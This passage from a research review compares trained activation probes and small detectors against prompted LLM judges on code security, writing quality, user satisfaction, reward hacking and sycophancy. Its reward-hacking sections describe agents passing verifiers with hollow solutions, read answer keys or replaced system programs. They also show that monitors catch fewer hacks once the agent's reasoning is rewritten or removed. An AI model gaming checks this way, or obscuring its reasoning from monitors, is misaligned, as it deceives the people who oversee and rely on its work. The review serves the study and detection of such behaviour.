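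A probe may therefore beat a written verdict using only information that the output probabilities also contain. Code review gives an extreme example. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) used five open models to review pairs of Python functions, one with a publicly disclosed vulnerability and the other with it fixed. When asked whether each function was vulnerable, the models gave the same written answer for both functions in 72–97% of pairs. The probability of "yes" still differed between the two functions, so it could at least be used to rank them.

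### Better prompts and fairer answer words

Wiryadi compared the probes with those probabilities under three prompts. He trained the probes on four types of weakness, such as code that lets an attacker alter a database query, and tested them on 147 pairs of functions with other types of weakness. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the vulnerable function scored higher, and guessing gives 50%.

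| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Devstral-Small | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 43.8 | 49.0 | 33.6 | 48.6 | 50.3 |
| Prompt with a few examples | 44.5 | 56.5 | 35.4 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| Prompt with reasoning first | 57.8 | 55.5 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| Probe | 61.2 | 66.2 | 60.8 | 66.9 | 63.4 |

Letting the model reason before it answered removed much of the probe's lead. The probe stayed ahead on every model, but its lead over the reasoning prompt was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. With 147 pairs, the test could easily miss a real lead of a few points. The probes were also far from reliable, misranking about a third or more of the pairs on every model.

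In other studies, prompting has closed less of the gap. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), models had to label each query by the capabilities it requires. When prompted with four worked examples, they got all three labels right for 68.0% of queries, while probes did so for 94.0%. Only the probe got all three right on 29.6% of queries, and only the prompted model did on 3.6%. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) told judges to ignore the length and position of the two answers they were comparing. Across six judges and four benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 0.568 to 0.617, while probes trained on 256 labels reached 0.682.

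A preference for certain answer words cannot explain every gap either. If a model leans towards "no" equally strongly on every text, all its scores fall but their order stays the same, and AUROC measures only the order. The Qwen2.5 3B judge in Rathmayr and colleagues' test almost never answered "yes", and its F1 at the 0.5 threshold was 0.239, but a constant preference for "no" would not have lowered its AUROC of 0.661. The same holds for Wiryadi's pairs, where both functions go through the same prompt, so only a preference that varies from text to text could lower the score.

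A model's preference for certain words can ruin the result when it must choose among more than two answers. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight models engineering drawings written out as text and tested whether they could name the relation between two elements from eight options, such as parallel, perpendicular or tangent. This isn't a judging task, but it separates the explanations unusually well. Linear probes reached an F1 of 0.683 to 0.725. Taking each model's most probable label instead gave 0.028 to 0.344, compared with 0.125 for guessing. Mistral-7B chose "Coincident" 99.8% of the time.

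The team then calibrated the answer words by estimating how strongly each model favours each label when the input has no content, and correcting its scores accordingly. F1 rose to between 0.142 and 0.380, still 0.345 to 0.562 behind the probes. Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped even less in the one model they tried, Qwen2.5-3B, raising its F1 from 0.089 to 0.138. The models had strong word preferences in this audit, but correcting for them recovered only a small part of the information the probes could extract.

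### Is the right verdict lost on the way out?

If a model's middle layers encode a correct verdict that later layers distort, a probe on the middle layers should detect it. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on 50 open judge models using the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, which contains pairs of answers where the worse one looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with the human labels on 45.6% of pairs, which is below chance, even after averaging over both answer orders. Probes on the same judges' hidden states reached 84.6%.

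Much of that lead came from surface features. On this benchmark, always picking the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time. When the team removed the influence of length, position and other surface features from the hidden states before training, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%. With shuffled labels it was 50.7%. With the surface features removed, the probes still led by 23 percentage points, down from 39, although the team could remove only the features they had measured.

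Researchers located the verdict by copying hidden states from one run of a judge into another and checking whether its answer changed. In the median judge, copying first changed the answer reliably 58% of the way through the layers. They also applied the model's own answer-word vectors to the intermediate states, a technique called the logit lens. Its reading first matched the final verdict at 91% of the depth. The states that determine the verdict therefore form well before the logit lens can read it.

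The intermediate readings did not reveal a correct verdict that later layers lost. On the adversarial pairs, the logit lens was wrong at every depth, and averaging its readings over all layers gave 46.1%. Only a trained probe found the better answer. A correct verdict may still exist in a form that the answer-word vectors can't detect. But when Mukherjee and Sitaram deleted the direction that carried the judges' bias towards longer answers, the bias disappeared and agreement with the human labels did not improve, so the bias was evidently not hiding a sound verdict.

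Contrast-pair probes provide similar evidence. Maiya and colleagues completed a model's reply once with "1" and once with "2", and read both hidden states after the last layer, so no later layer could lose the signal. Their probes still agreed with people better than the model's own choice did. The comparison is not exact, because they read the states at the answer token, one position after the model would make its choice. But the result suggests that information about which text is better can reach the last layer without being used in the model's answer.

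The lead is also small or absent on many benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared a simpler probe with verdicts averaged over both answer orders on eight benchmarks. The probe scored 0.30 higher on LLMBar, 0.16 higher on RewardBench 2, and between 0.02 lower and 0.05 higher on the other six. Its gain over the raw verdict tended to be larger on benchmarks where length alone better predicted the human label (a rank correlation of 0.90). On two further sets, where judges graded one answer at a time against a rubric, reading the hidden states gave no advantage.

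That last result seems to conflict with the large gap Rathmayr and colleagues found, since the insurer also checks one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute the result to the format, which has no rival answer whose length or position could mislead the judge. The amount of training data may also explain the difference, because each rubric set had only 80 human scores, while RAGTruth had 15,090 labelled answers.

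### What the probe owes to its labels

A probe that needs no labels would be the cleanest test of whether it merely learns the task. Maiya and colleagues built one. For each pair of texts, they took the state *a* for the completion "1" and the state *b* for the completion "2", and computed

*d* = (*a* − mean of all *a*) − (*b* − mean of all *b*)

The subtraction cancels what the two states share, including most of the content of the texts. Removing the means cancels the fixed difference between the tokens "1" and "2". If the remaining differences mostly reflect which completion the model represents as right, the direction along which *d* varies most should separate better completions from worse ones. Principal component analysis finds that direction, but someone must still decide which end means "better".

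These unsupervised probes agreed with the reference judgements better than zero-shot prompting did in every model tested except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The tests covered text quality and common-sense reasoning, with models of up to 123 billion parameters. The prompted baseline used the models' probabilities and averaged over both orders, so neither rounding nor a fixed preference for "1" explains the result. Because the probes were trained without labels, labels cannot be the only source of a probe's lead, at least when the model compares two texts. Training on 5,000 labelled examples improved agreement further, more for text quality, where human raters' tastes vary, than for common sense.

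The audit of engineering drawings shows how much labels can contribute in another setting. Liang and colleagues also trained probes on copies of the models with random weights. Those probes reached an F1 of 0.475 to 0.546, compared with 0.678 to 0.720 for the real models. Around two thirds of the probes' score above chance was therefore available from models that had learned nothing. Decision trees trained on the drawings' raw numbers, without a language model, reached about 0.70. The numbers in the text largely determine the answer, and a classifier with enough labels can learn the rule.

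The pretrained models mattered more when labels were few. The team gave every method the same 400 examples, 50 for each relation. Decision trees reached at most 0.484, while probes on three pretrained models reached 0.611 to 0.627. The team also used the 400 examples to fine-tune the models lightly with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights and leaves the originals fixed. The models' own answers scored 0.089 to 0.141 before fine-tuning and 0.637 to 0.699 after it, slightly better than the probes. Giving the models some labels therefore closed most of the gap that remained after calibration.

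LoRA can change a model's hidden states as well as the step from those states to words. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the models something new, or it may only have taught them to report relations their hidden states already encoded. Liang and colleagues draw neither conclusion.

Fine-tuning has sometimes done worse than probing. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that LoRA beat a small probe trained on the same labels, with an average accuracy of 0.724 against the probe's 0.634. But when they retrained all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels, without tuning the training recipe, it scored 0.659 and the probe scored 0.753. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B did no better than the same model with a prompt, and Maiya and colleagues' probes beat both kinds of fine-tuning on Gemma 2 models. Whether fine-tuning beats probing seems to depend on the recipe and the task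 as much as on the labels.

Even when a model's hidden states contain an answer, the model may not use it. Liang and colleagues shifted the states of three models from "no constraint" towards "parallel", along the line between the average states for those labels. The models switched to "parallel" in at most 7% of cases, about as often as after shifts in random directions.

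## Do probes beat frontier models that judge zero-shot?

Researchers have compared trained probes with zero-shot frontier judges on writing quality, user satisfaction, reward hacking and sycophancy. Probes or closely related classifiers beat the judges in most of the headline results. Some of those leads are smaller than they first appear, and one may come mainly from the labelling method. On reward hacking, the trained detector seems to do much worse than the judge when neither can read the agent's written reasoning.

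### Writing quality

The broadest comparison is *JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark with 95 evaluation settings, including creative writing, summaries, safety, ten languages and 33 genres. In each setting, a method compares two texts and tries to pick the one that the annotators preferred. The probe uses activations from a layer of Qwen3-32B chosen by cross-validation. *JudgeBreak* compares it with zero-shot GPT-5.4 and several reward models, which are trained on people's choices between answers to output a quality score.

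The probes averaged 78.1% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best external judge, but they came first in only 43 of the 95 settings. If the 70.1% is an average over the best external judge in each setting, the probes must have won those 43 settings by about 18 points or more on average. The average lead of eight points is therefore a poor guide to what to expect on a particular task.

The most dramatic result comes from creative writing that experts had assessed on 14 dimensions. Probes agreed with the experts 96% of the time, and reward models only 11–15% of the time. Scores that far below 50% mean the reward models reliably gave higher scores to the text the experts liked less. Anyone with enough labels to train a probe could notice this and reverse the verdicts, which would raise the reward models' accuracy to 85–89% and cut the gap from about 80 points to about 10. This comparison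 is also with reward models, not with GPT-5.4. On academic reviews and advertising copy, the probes scored 85% and the judges they were compared with scored 57%.

Choosing a good layer improved accuracy by eight points on average, as much as the probes' lead over the best external judge. The benefit appeared in six models from four families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, but the best layer differed between architectures. A team that trained its probe on an arbitrary layer could easily lose the advantage.

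*JudgeBreak* also tested GPT-5.4 with prompts tuned by DSPy, a toolkit that automatically searches for better prompts. This is a fairer test than the zero-shot one because prompt tuning, like probe training, uses examples. Tuning narrowed the gap on some tasks, but GPT-5.4 still did worse than the probes on the hardest creative and specialised tasks, and its verdicts still changed with the order of the texts.

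Models trained on labels can beat a frontier judge without a probe. In *LitBench* (2025), reward models trained on creative-writing preferences beat the best zero-shot judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 73%. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025), a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters beat one-shot GPT-5 on every measure except precision.

No method did well where the annotators disagreed. Accuracy never exceeded 57% on preferences from people in different cultures or on judgements of creativity from Chatbot Arena. The insurer would face this limit if it wanted to score the tone of its answers. The limit matters less for whether a claim deadline is 60 days, because that can be checked against the policy.

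### User satisfaction

Few users rate a chatbot's answers, so companies have to infer from conversations whether users are satisfied. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compares a probe built for this at Alibaba with Qwen3-Max, a large closed model the company released in 2025.

Their observer, Qwen3-14B, receives the conversation and a scoring rubric. The software then completes the observer's reply twice, much as Maiya and colleagues did, once with the grade "5" and once with the grade "1". It subtracts one final-token state from the other:

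*d* = *h*("5") − *h*("1")

Partial least squares, a regression method, then finds five directions in *d* that vary most closely with the experts' grades and combines them into a score. The regression also uses the length of *d* and its distance from the average *d*, which makes the method slightly nonlinear in the hidden states.

The main test uses 700 conversations from Alibaba's logs, which senior experts graded from 1 to 5 for "user acceptance". The grades are based on the user's reactions, with strong praise earning a 5, repeating an unanswered question a 2, and insults a 1. A detector can therefore rely on what the user says in response to an answer, which the insurer's checker would not have because it screens answers before sending them.

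Sun and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between two sets of grades with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The paper also reports the ordinary correlation and repeats the experiment on HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people graded how wordy responses are.

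| Method | User acceptance, alpha | User acceptance, correlation | Wordiness, alpha | Wordiness, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-14B | 0.796 | 0.806 | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 0.727 | 0.733 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 0.619 | 0.623 | 0.326 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3-Max, prompted | 0.733 | 0.739 | 0.153 | 0.622 |

On user acceptance, the larger probe beats Qwen3-Max by a statistically significant margin, and the smaller probe roughly matches it. The team tried three prompts for each judge and used the one that worked best, so a careless prompt does not explain the result. The prompts asked for a grade alone, a grade followed by a reason, or a reason followed by a grade. Qwen3-Max's alpha ranged from 0.690 to 0.733 across the three.

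The probe's training method made a bigger difference than the judge's prompt. Most conversations in the logs have middling grades, so the team trained on fewer typical conversations and repeated the unusual ones. Without this rebalancing, the 14B probe's alpha fell from 0.796 to 0.615, well below Qwen3-Max and no better than prompting Qwen3-14B. Replacing partial least squares with principal component analysis, which ignores the grades, lowered alpha to 0.552. An insurer that trained a probe on its raw logs might therefore get a worse judge than a prompted frontier model.

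Most of the probe's large lead in alpha on wordiness comes from the scale of the grades. Its lead in correlation is 0.074. Suppose people grade three responses 2, 3 and 4, and a judge grades them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, but alpha, with squared differences as the measure of disagreement, is 0.55. Qwen3-Max made a similar error, giving a 5 to many responses that people had graded 3 or 4. The probe learned the human raters' scale from its training examples, and a few labelled examples might have corrected the judge's grades too.

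### A dataset of agents that cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from AI agents that work at a computer's command line. A program called a verifier automatically tests the result of each task, and an agent can sometimes pass the test without doing the work.

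They began with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and added an instruction to look for ways around the verifier. After more than 40,000 attempts, they had 395 tasks that at least one agent seemed to have hacked. A second round of attempts, with automated classification and manual spot checks, confirmed 331 of them. The agents were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

The dataset contains 3,632 transcripts of successful hacks and 2,352 transcripts of agents that were never told to cheat and solved the task properly. In 2,243 of the hacks, the agent wrote a hollow solution, which passes the tests but has no working logic. In others, the agent made up the expected output, read the answer key or replaced system programs. A language model sorted the first-round transcripts into hacks and legitimate solutions, so some of the labels may favour judges that work in a similar way.

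A transcript in which the agent announces that it will cheat is too easy to detect, so Bercovich and colleagues tested a GPT-5.4 judge on three versions of each hack's transcript. The original contains everything the agent wrote. In the rewritten version, a language model has removed open references to hacking from the agent's messages but kept the technical content. The stripped version contains only the agent's commands and their results. The judge gave each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

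| Version of the hacks | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.968 | 82% |
| Rewritten | 0.947 | 62% |
| Stripped | 0.917 | 44% |

The AUROC falls only slightly from the first row to the last, but the detection rate almost halves. AUROC therefore greatly understates the loss for a company that can tolerate few false alarms.

The result also depended on which agent had cheated. With the stripped versions, AUROC was 0.954 for hacks by GPT-5.4, 0.935 for those by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.881 for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4, the judge, did best on its own hacks, but those may have been more obvious.

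### A small detector against GPT-5.4

Belenky and colleagues trained their detector on these transcripts. Its encoder is a purpose-trained network of about 14 million parameters, not a frozen language model, and took 15 hours to train on a laptop. The result is therefore evidence about small trained detectors and only indirectly about observer probes.

Three yes-or-no labels guided the encoder's training: whether the agent got the reward, whether it hacked the task, and whether it had received the instruction to hack. A successful hack is (1, 1, 1), and an ordinary honest solution is (1, 0, 0). The encoder turns each transcript into a vector of length 1, and training pushes the distance between two vectors towards

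target distance = 2 × (number of labels that differ) / 3

A hack and an ordinary solution differ in two labels, so their vectors should end up 4/3 apart. Two hacks should end up with the same vector. The team then fitted a logistic regression to the finished vectors to separate hacks from everything else.

They removed about a third of the rewritten hacks, in which the agent still referred to its instruction to cheat, and used the rest. The training and test data share no tasks but come from the same three agent models, so the test does not measure how well the detector would work on an unfamiliar agent model.

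On 690 test transcripts, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Belenky and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 with the prompt that Bercovich and colleagues had published, and it reached 0.951 and caught 71%. However, they tested the judge on a different set of cases, which left out 248 transcripts of agents that had been told to cheat but had not produced a rewarded hack. The judge gave these transcripts a median suspicion score of 0.94, and Belenky and colleagues thought it unfair to count this against it. Bercovich and colleagues describe some of them simply as attempts that earned no reward, so they may include failed attempts to cheat.

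The paper also contains a matched comparison, on the 442 transcripts that the judge scored:

| Detector | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder with linear probe | 0.965 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4, zero-shot | 0.951 | 71% |

The detector's advantage is larger on the same cases than in the headline figures. The detection rates are less certain than the AUROCs because the set has only 219 honest transcripts. A 5% false-alarm rate allows about 11 false alarms among them, so a few unusual transcripts can move the threshold and change the detection rate by several points.

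The data may also give the trained detector a clue unrelated to cheating. A language model had rewritten the agent's messages in every hack, but not in the honest transcripts. A detector trained on thousands of these examples can learn to recognise the rewriting model's style, while a zero-shot judge has no examples to learn it from. In the matched set, all the hacking agents had also been told to cheat and none of the honest ones had, so any remaining trace of that instruction would help too.

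In a related experiment, the team asked Claude Haiku to rewrite the reasoning in 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language. The detector still caught 23 of them, though its average score fell from 0.89 to 0.62. This doesn't settle the question, because the detector may be responding to the rewriting itself. Rewriting the honest transcripts in the same way would show whether the detector starts to flag them too.

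The detector also relied heavily on single steps of a transcript. Deleting the step that most influenced the detector's score lowered its detection rate from 91% to 64% and its AUROC from 0.965 to 0.916. The same deletions lowered the judge's detection rate from 71% to 60% and its AUROC from 0.951 to 0.939. This test is harder on the detector because the team chose the steps by their effect on the detector's score. The most influential steps tended to be early ones in which the agent inspected the verifier. Still, removing them hurt both methods, which suggests that both use some of the same evidence.

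### Removing the agent's reasoning

An agent's written reasoning may be missing or misleading, so a detector that can judge from actions alone is more useful. Belenky and colleagues removed the agent's messages from the test transcripts but kept the commands and their results. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.62, and it caught only 9% of hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

That figure understates how much the actions reveal, because the detector had never trained on transcripts without reasoning. A second encoder with the same design and training tasks, but trained on stripped transcripts, reached 0.76 and caught 23%. It could not have used the style of the rewritten messages, so part of the signal comes from the agents' actions. It responded to commands that search for the verifier or look for hidden answers, but missed many hacks that consisted mostly of ordinary file browsing.

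| Detector | AUROC with reasoning | AUROC without reasoning | Caught without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained with reasoning | 0.947 | 0.621 | 9% |
| Encoder trained without reasoning | – | 0.763 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4, from Bercovich and colleagues | 0.947 | 0.917 | 44% |

The judge seems far better in this condition, but the two tests are only loosely comparable. Bercovich and colleagues used all 3,632 hacks, while the encoders were tested on 690 transcripts, including the harder cases in which agents received the instruction but did not hack. When reasoning was present, leaving those cases out raised the detector's AUROC by only 0.018.

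The two studies also seem to have treated honest transcripts differently. Belenky and colleagues stripped the reasoning from every transcript in the test. In Bercovich and colleagues' results, the honest transcripts have the same average suspicion score, 0.1777, in all three conditions, so the judge seems to have scored them only once, with their reasoning intact. The stripped condition would then compare hacks without reasoning to honest work with it. An honest agent's explanations may reassure the judge and make the two groups easier to separate. A fair test would strip both groups and give the same transcripts to the judge and the detector.

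GPT-5.4 probably has an advantage here. It can work out what an unfamiliar series of commands would do, whereas the encoder has only what it learned from 5,689 transcripts. A frozen observer with billions of parameters might retain more of that ability than the small encoder, but neither group tested one. An own-state probe might also depend less on the written reasoning.

### Cheap judges can detect cheating too

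The insurer can use a less expensive model as its judge. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking and tested six inexpensive models on six of them. The 5,021 test cases ranged from short answers that exploit a grading rule to long transcripts of agents using tools. Each model received the same prompt and gave its reasons and a probability that the answer was a hack.

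| Zero-shot judge | AUROC, all cases together | AUROC, average over sources | False alarms at the 0.5 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 0.938 | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% |

The figures for Grok leave out one difficult source because the provider withdrew the model before testing finished. Quan and colleagues did not test a probe, and they added *Terminal Wrench* to their collection only after the experiments, so these AUROCs cannot show whether probes or judges are better. They suggest, however, that a detector has to do very well to beat even a cheap judge, if the judge is well chosen. GPT-5 Nano would flag more than a third of honest answers at the default threshold.

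Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did worse on the long transcripts in MALT and TRACE, the two sources in which agents use tools over many steps. Qwen's AUROC was 0.878 on these two and 0.978 on the other sources, while Gemini's was 0.902 and 0.978. GPT-5 Nano did better on the long transcripts, with an AUROC of 0.871 compared with 0.805 on the other sources. The sources also differ in their types of cheating and in how people checked the labels, so length may not be the only cause of these differences.

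Quan and colleagues also removed the agents' reasoning, on a fixed set of 800 cases. Qwen Flash's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950, and GPT-5 Nano's stayed at 0.816. On a larger set, the AUROC of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, rose from 0.779 to 0.849, perhaps because the reasoning had distracted or misled it. These results fit the small drop that Bercovich and colleagues found for GPT-5.4. A capable prompted judge seems to lose some accuracy without the reasoning, but far less than Belenky and colleagues' detector did.

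Fine-tuning a small model on labelled data did not reliably make it as accurate as the best zero-shot judges. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five of the six sources and tested it on the sixth, holding out each source in turn. Its average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, still below the 0.943 and 0.951 of the two best zero-shot judges that completed the test. On one held-out source, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. When the training and test data both included all six sources, the fine-tuned model reached 0.997. This contrast is a reason for caution about Belenky and colleagues' result, because they trained and tested their detector on one dataset with the same three agents, although fine-tuning differs from probing.

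### Sycophancy and the labels behind 98%

The widest gap between a classifier and a frontier judge is in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026). Its classifier sorted replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 60.0% when the prompt defined sycophancy and 63.9% when it also included examples. Guessing would give 33%.

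The observer is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the classifier uses features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 19 of 32. To choose the features, the team had a language model write neutral replies to prompts in which a person describes themselves and asks a question. The model then rewrote each reply three times in succession to make it more sycophantic, and three times in the opposite direction, which gave a scale from −3 to +3. The team kept only the features whose average strength rose steadily from neutral towards either end, and trained the classifier on the replies at −3, 0 and +3.

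A logistic regression on all the autoencoder's features also reached 98.3%, so this selection did not produce the high score. Selecting features helped more on three sets of new scenarios, where the best classifier scored 98–100% and the one without selection scored 90–97%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only judge the team ran on those sets, scored 64–87% when it had examples.

The labels are the main problem. Each reply is labelled by the instruction that produced it, not by a person's opinion of the result. As a check, the team had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the replies from −10 for extreme rejection to +10 for extreme sycophancy. The replies labelled neutral averaged 6.0, with a median of 8. The team suggests that chat models are somewhat sycophantic even when told to be neutral.

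If so, a judge is marked wrong for correctly calling such a reply sycophantic. A judge that recognised every reply at the two extremes but called all the neutral ones sycophantic would score 67%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's result. The classifier avoids this problem because it learned from its training examples how this dataset separates neutral replies from sycophantic ones. Much of its 98.3% may therefore reflect familiarity with the labels, so the gap is weak evidence that Gemini is bad at recognising sycophancy.

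The sycophantic replies at the top of the scale (+3) are also unusually easy to spot. Some address the user as a supreme being or consist of long lists of compliments. A language model rated the replies for particular traits from 0 to 4. The +3 replies averaged 4.0 for open flattery but only 0.96 for agreeing with the user's beliefs, below the neutral replies' average of 1.56. The total strength of the selected features correlated at 0.75 with flattery and 0.03 with agreement. The test therefore provides little evidence about detecting a chatbot that quietly endorses a user's mistake.

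Bohacek and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states of 11 layers without the autoencoder. These probes all scored between 94.5% and 97.3%, and the one at layer 5 reached 95.3%. Such an early layer may be enough because the class can almost be predicted from vocabulary alone. The dataset is also small, with 25 prompts at seven levels in the main set.

A better comparison would have people label natural replies for sycophancy, then give the judge and the classifier the same replies and the same definition. The judge should also be able to give a graded score, so that using a different threshold for "neutral" would not count as a failure to detect sycophancy.

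### Would a newer judge change the result?

GPT-5.4, from early 2026, is the most recent judge in any of these comparisons with a probe or a trained detector, so none includes the frontier models of late 2026. Those models are more capable in general and may well be better at tracing what an agent's commands do, though a newer or more capable model is not always a better judge.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers graded them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the grades differed by at least two points out of five. The team estimates that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

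The best model, Fable 5, agreed on 60% of pairs, only narrowly above the 50% that guessing gives. No other model did clearly better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored close to 50%, although they came out later and were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by plus or minus about ten percentage points, so the benchmark cannot rank the models reliably. Newer models did not clearly score higher. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the comparison was unfair to both sides, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little before answering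 and could not search the web.

Nobody has published a probe's score on these pairs, and 92 are too few to train and test one with much precision. The result also concerns a matter of taste on which experts often disagree. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before their discussions. The result therefore doesn't show that judges have made equally little progress on detecting a fabricated deadline or a hacked test.

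### Wins, ties and losses

Differences of less than 0.02 count as ties in the table, which gives matched figures where they exist. It omits *RH-Detect* and *TASTE*, which tested no probes. None of these comparisons tests the insurer's own task, checking an answer against documents.

| Test | Trained side | Judge | Trained side's score | Judge's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JudgeBreak*, average accuracy | Probe on Qwen3-32B | Best of GPT-5.4 (2026) and reward models | 78.1% | 70.1% | Win on average, but first in only 43 of 95 settings |
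| *JudgeBreak*, where annotators disagree | Probe on Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.4 (2026) and reward models | At most 57% | At most 57% | Neither is useful |
| Sun and colleagues, user acceptance, alpha | Probe on Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-Max (2025) | 0.796 | 0.733 | Win |
| Sun and colleagues, user acceptance, alpha | Probe on Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Max (2025) | 0.727 | 0.733 | Tie |
| Sun and colleagues, wordiness, correlation | Probe on Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-Max (2025) | 0.696 | 0.622 | Win |
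| Belenky and colleagues, AUROC | Probe on a purpose-trained encoder | GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.965 | 0.951 | Tie |
| Belenky and colleagues, caught at 5% false alarms | Probe on a purpose-trained encoder | GPT-5.4 (2026) | 91% | 71% | Win, possibly helped by the rewritten hacks |
| Reward hacking without reasoning, AUROC | Encoder retrained without reasoning | GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.763 | 0.917 | Loss, on different test cases |
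| Bohacek and colleagues, accuracy | Classifier on features of Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.3% | 60.0–63.9% | Win, with labels that favour the classifier |

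## How much of a probe's lead comes from its labelled examples?

In most of the comparisons that probes won, the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same kind as the test cases, while the frontier judge was given only an instruction. For instance, Sun and colleagues' probe was trained on conversations graded by experts, while Qwen3-Max was given a written rubric. The probe's lead may therefore come from its examples rather than from the observer's hidden states.

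Labelled examples teach a probe what the labellers count as a fault, as well as how to detect it. Suppose the insurer's reviewers mark an answer as unsupported if it adds that most claims are paid within a week, which is true but appears nowhere in the policy. A probe trained on their labels can learn this rule. A zero-shot judge prompted to look for invented facts may accept the answer and lose points, even though it is no worse at reading policies.

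Giving the judge the same labels would split the probe's lead into two parts:

probe − zero-shot judge = (judge with labels − zero-shot judge) + (probe − judge with labels)

If a judge scores 70 zero-shot and 78 with labelled examples, and the probe scores 80, then the labels account for eight points of the probe's ten-point lead. The other two may come from the hidden states or from other differences between the two models. Other kinds of model can use the labels too, and comparing the probe with each one tests a different explanation for its lead.

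| Rival with the same labels | What it would mean if the rival matched the probe |
|---|---|
| Frontier judge with a tuned prompt | The judge mostly lacked a good description of the task |
| Observer fine-tuned as a judge | Reading a frozen model has no special advantage |
| Small text encoder, fine-tuned | The task doesn't need a large model's hidden states |
| Bag-of-words model, which only counts words | Vocabulary alone gives the answer away |

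*JudgeBreak* tried the first of these with GPT-5.4. Most of the other evidence comes from studies that lack either a probe or a frontier judge.

### What labels do for a prompted model

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) measured how much labels help a model whose hidden states are inaccessible. They took 24 papers on language processing and replaced each paper's classifier with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every permitted answer. Without labels, Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of 46 test sets. These were all eight test sets where the paper's method had not been trained on the paper's labels, and only four of the 38 where it had. They chose 15 of the papers as likely hard cases, so the sample leans towards difficult tasks.

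On 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short, the team attributed the shortfall mainly to a rule that annotators followed but that is not apparent from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev took the name literally and applied the label to 85 posts, compared with the annotators' 150.

The team then allowed 500 training labels, plus several hundred more for choosing between versions, in 13 test configurations. They measured the share of the gap that each method closed:

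share closed = (score with labels − zero-shot score) / (paper's score − zero-shot score)

On a test of detecting stance in tweets, Jev scored 60.7 without labelled examples and 77.0 with them, while the paper's method scored 81.2. The labelled examples closed 16.3 points of the 20.5-point gap, or about 80%.

| Use of the labels | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities | 23% |
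| Tuning Jev's questions | 72% |
| Fine-tuning a small text encoder | 59% |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 97% |

Tuning the questions involves a classifier much like a probe. A language model proposes many questions about each text, Jev answers them, and a logistic regression turns the answers' probabilities into a verdict. This classifier uses Jev's outputs where a probe would use hidden states, and still closes most of the gap. The team developed the search on eight of the 13 configurations, including their test data, which could inflate its results. On the other five, the median share of the gap closed was also 72%, although individual results ranged from 33% to 106%. The study didn't include a probe, so we can't tell whether using hidden states would have closed more of the gap.

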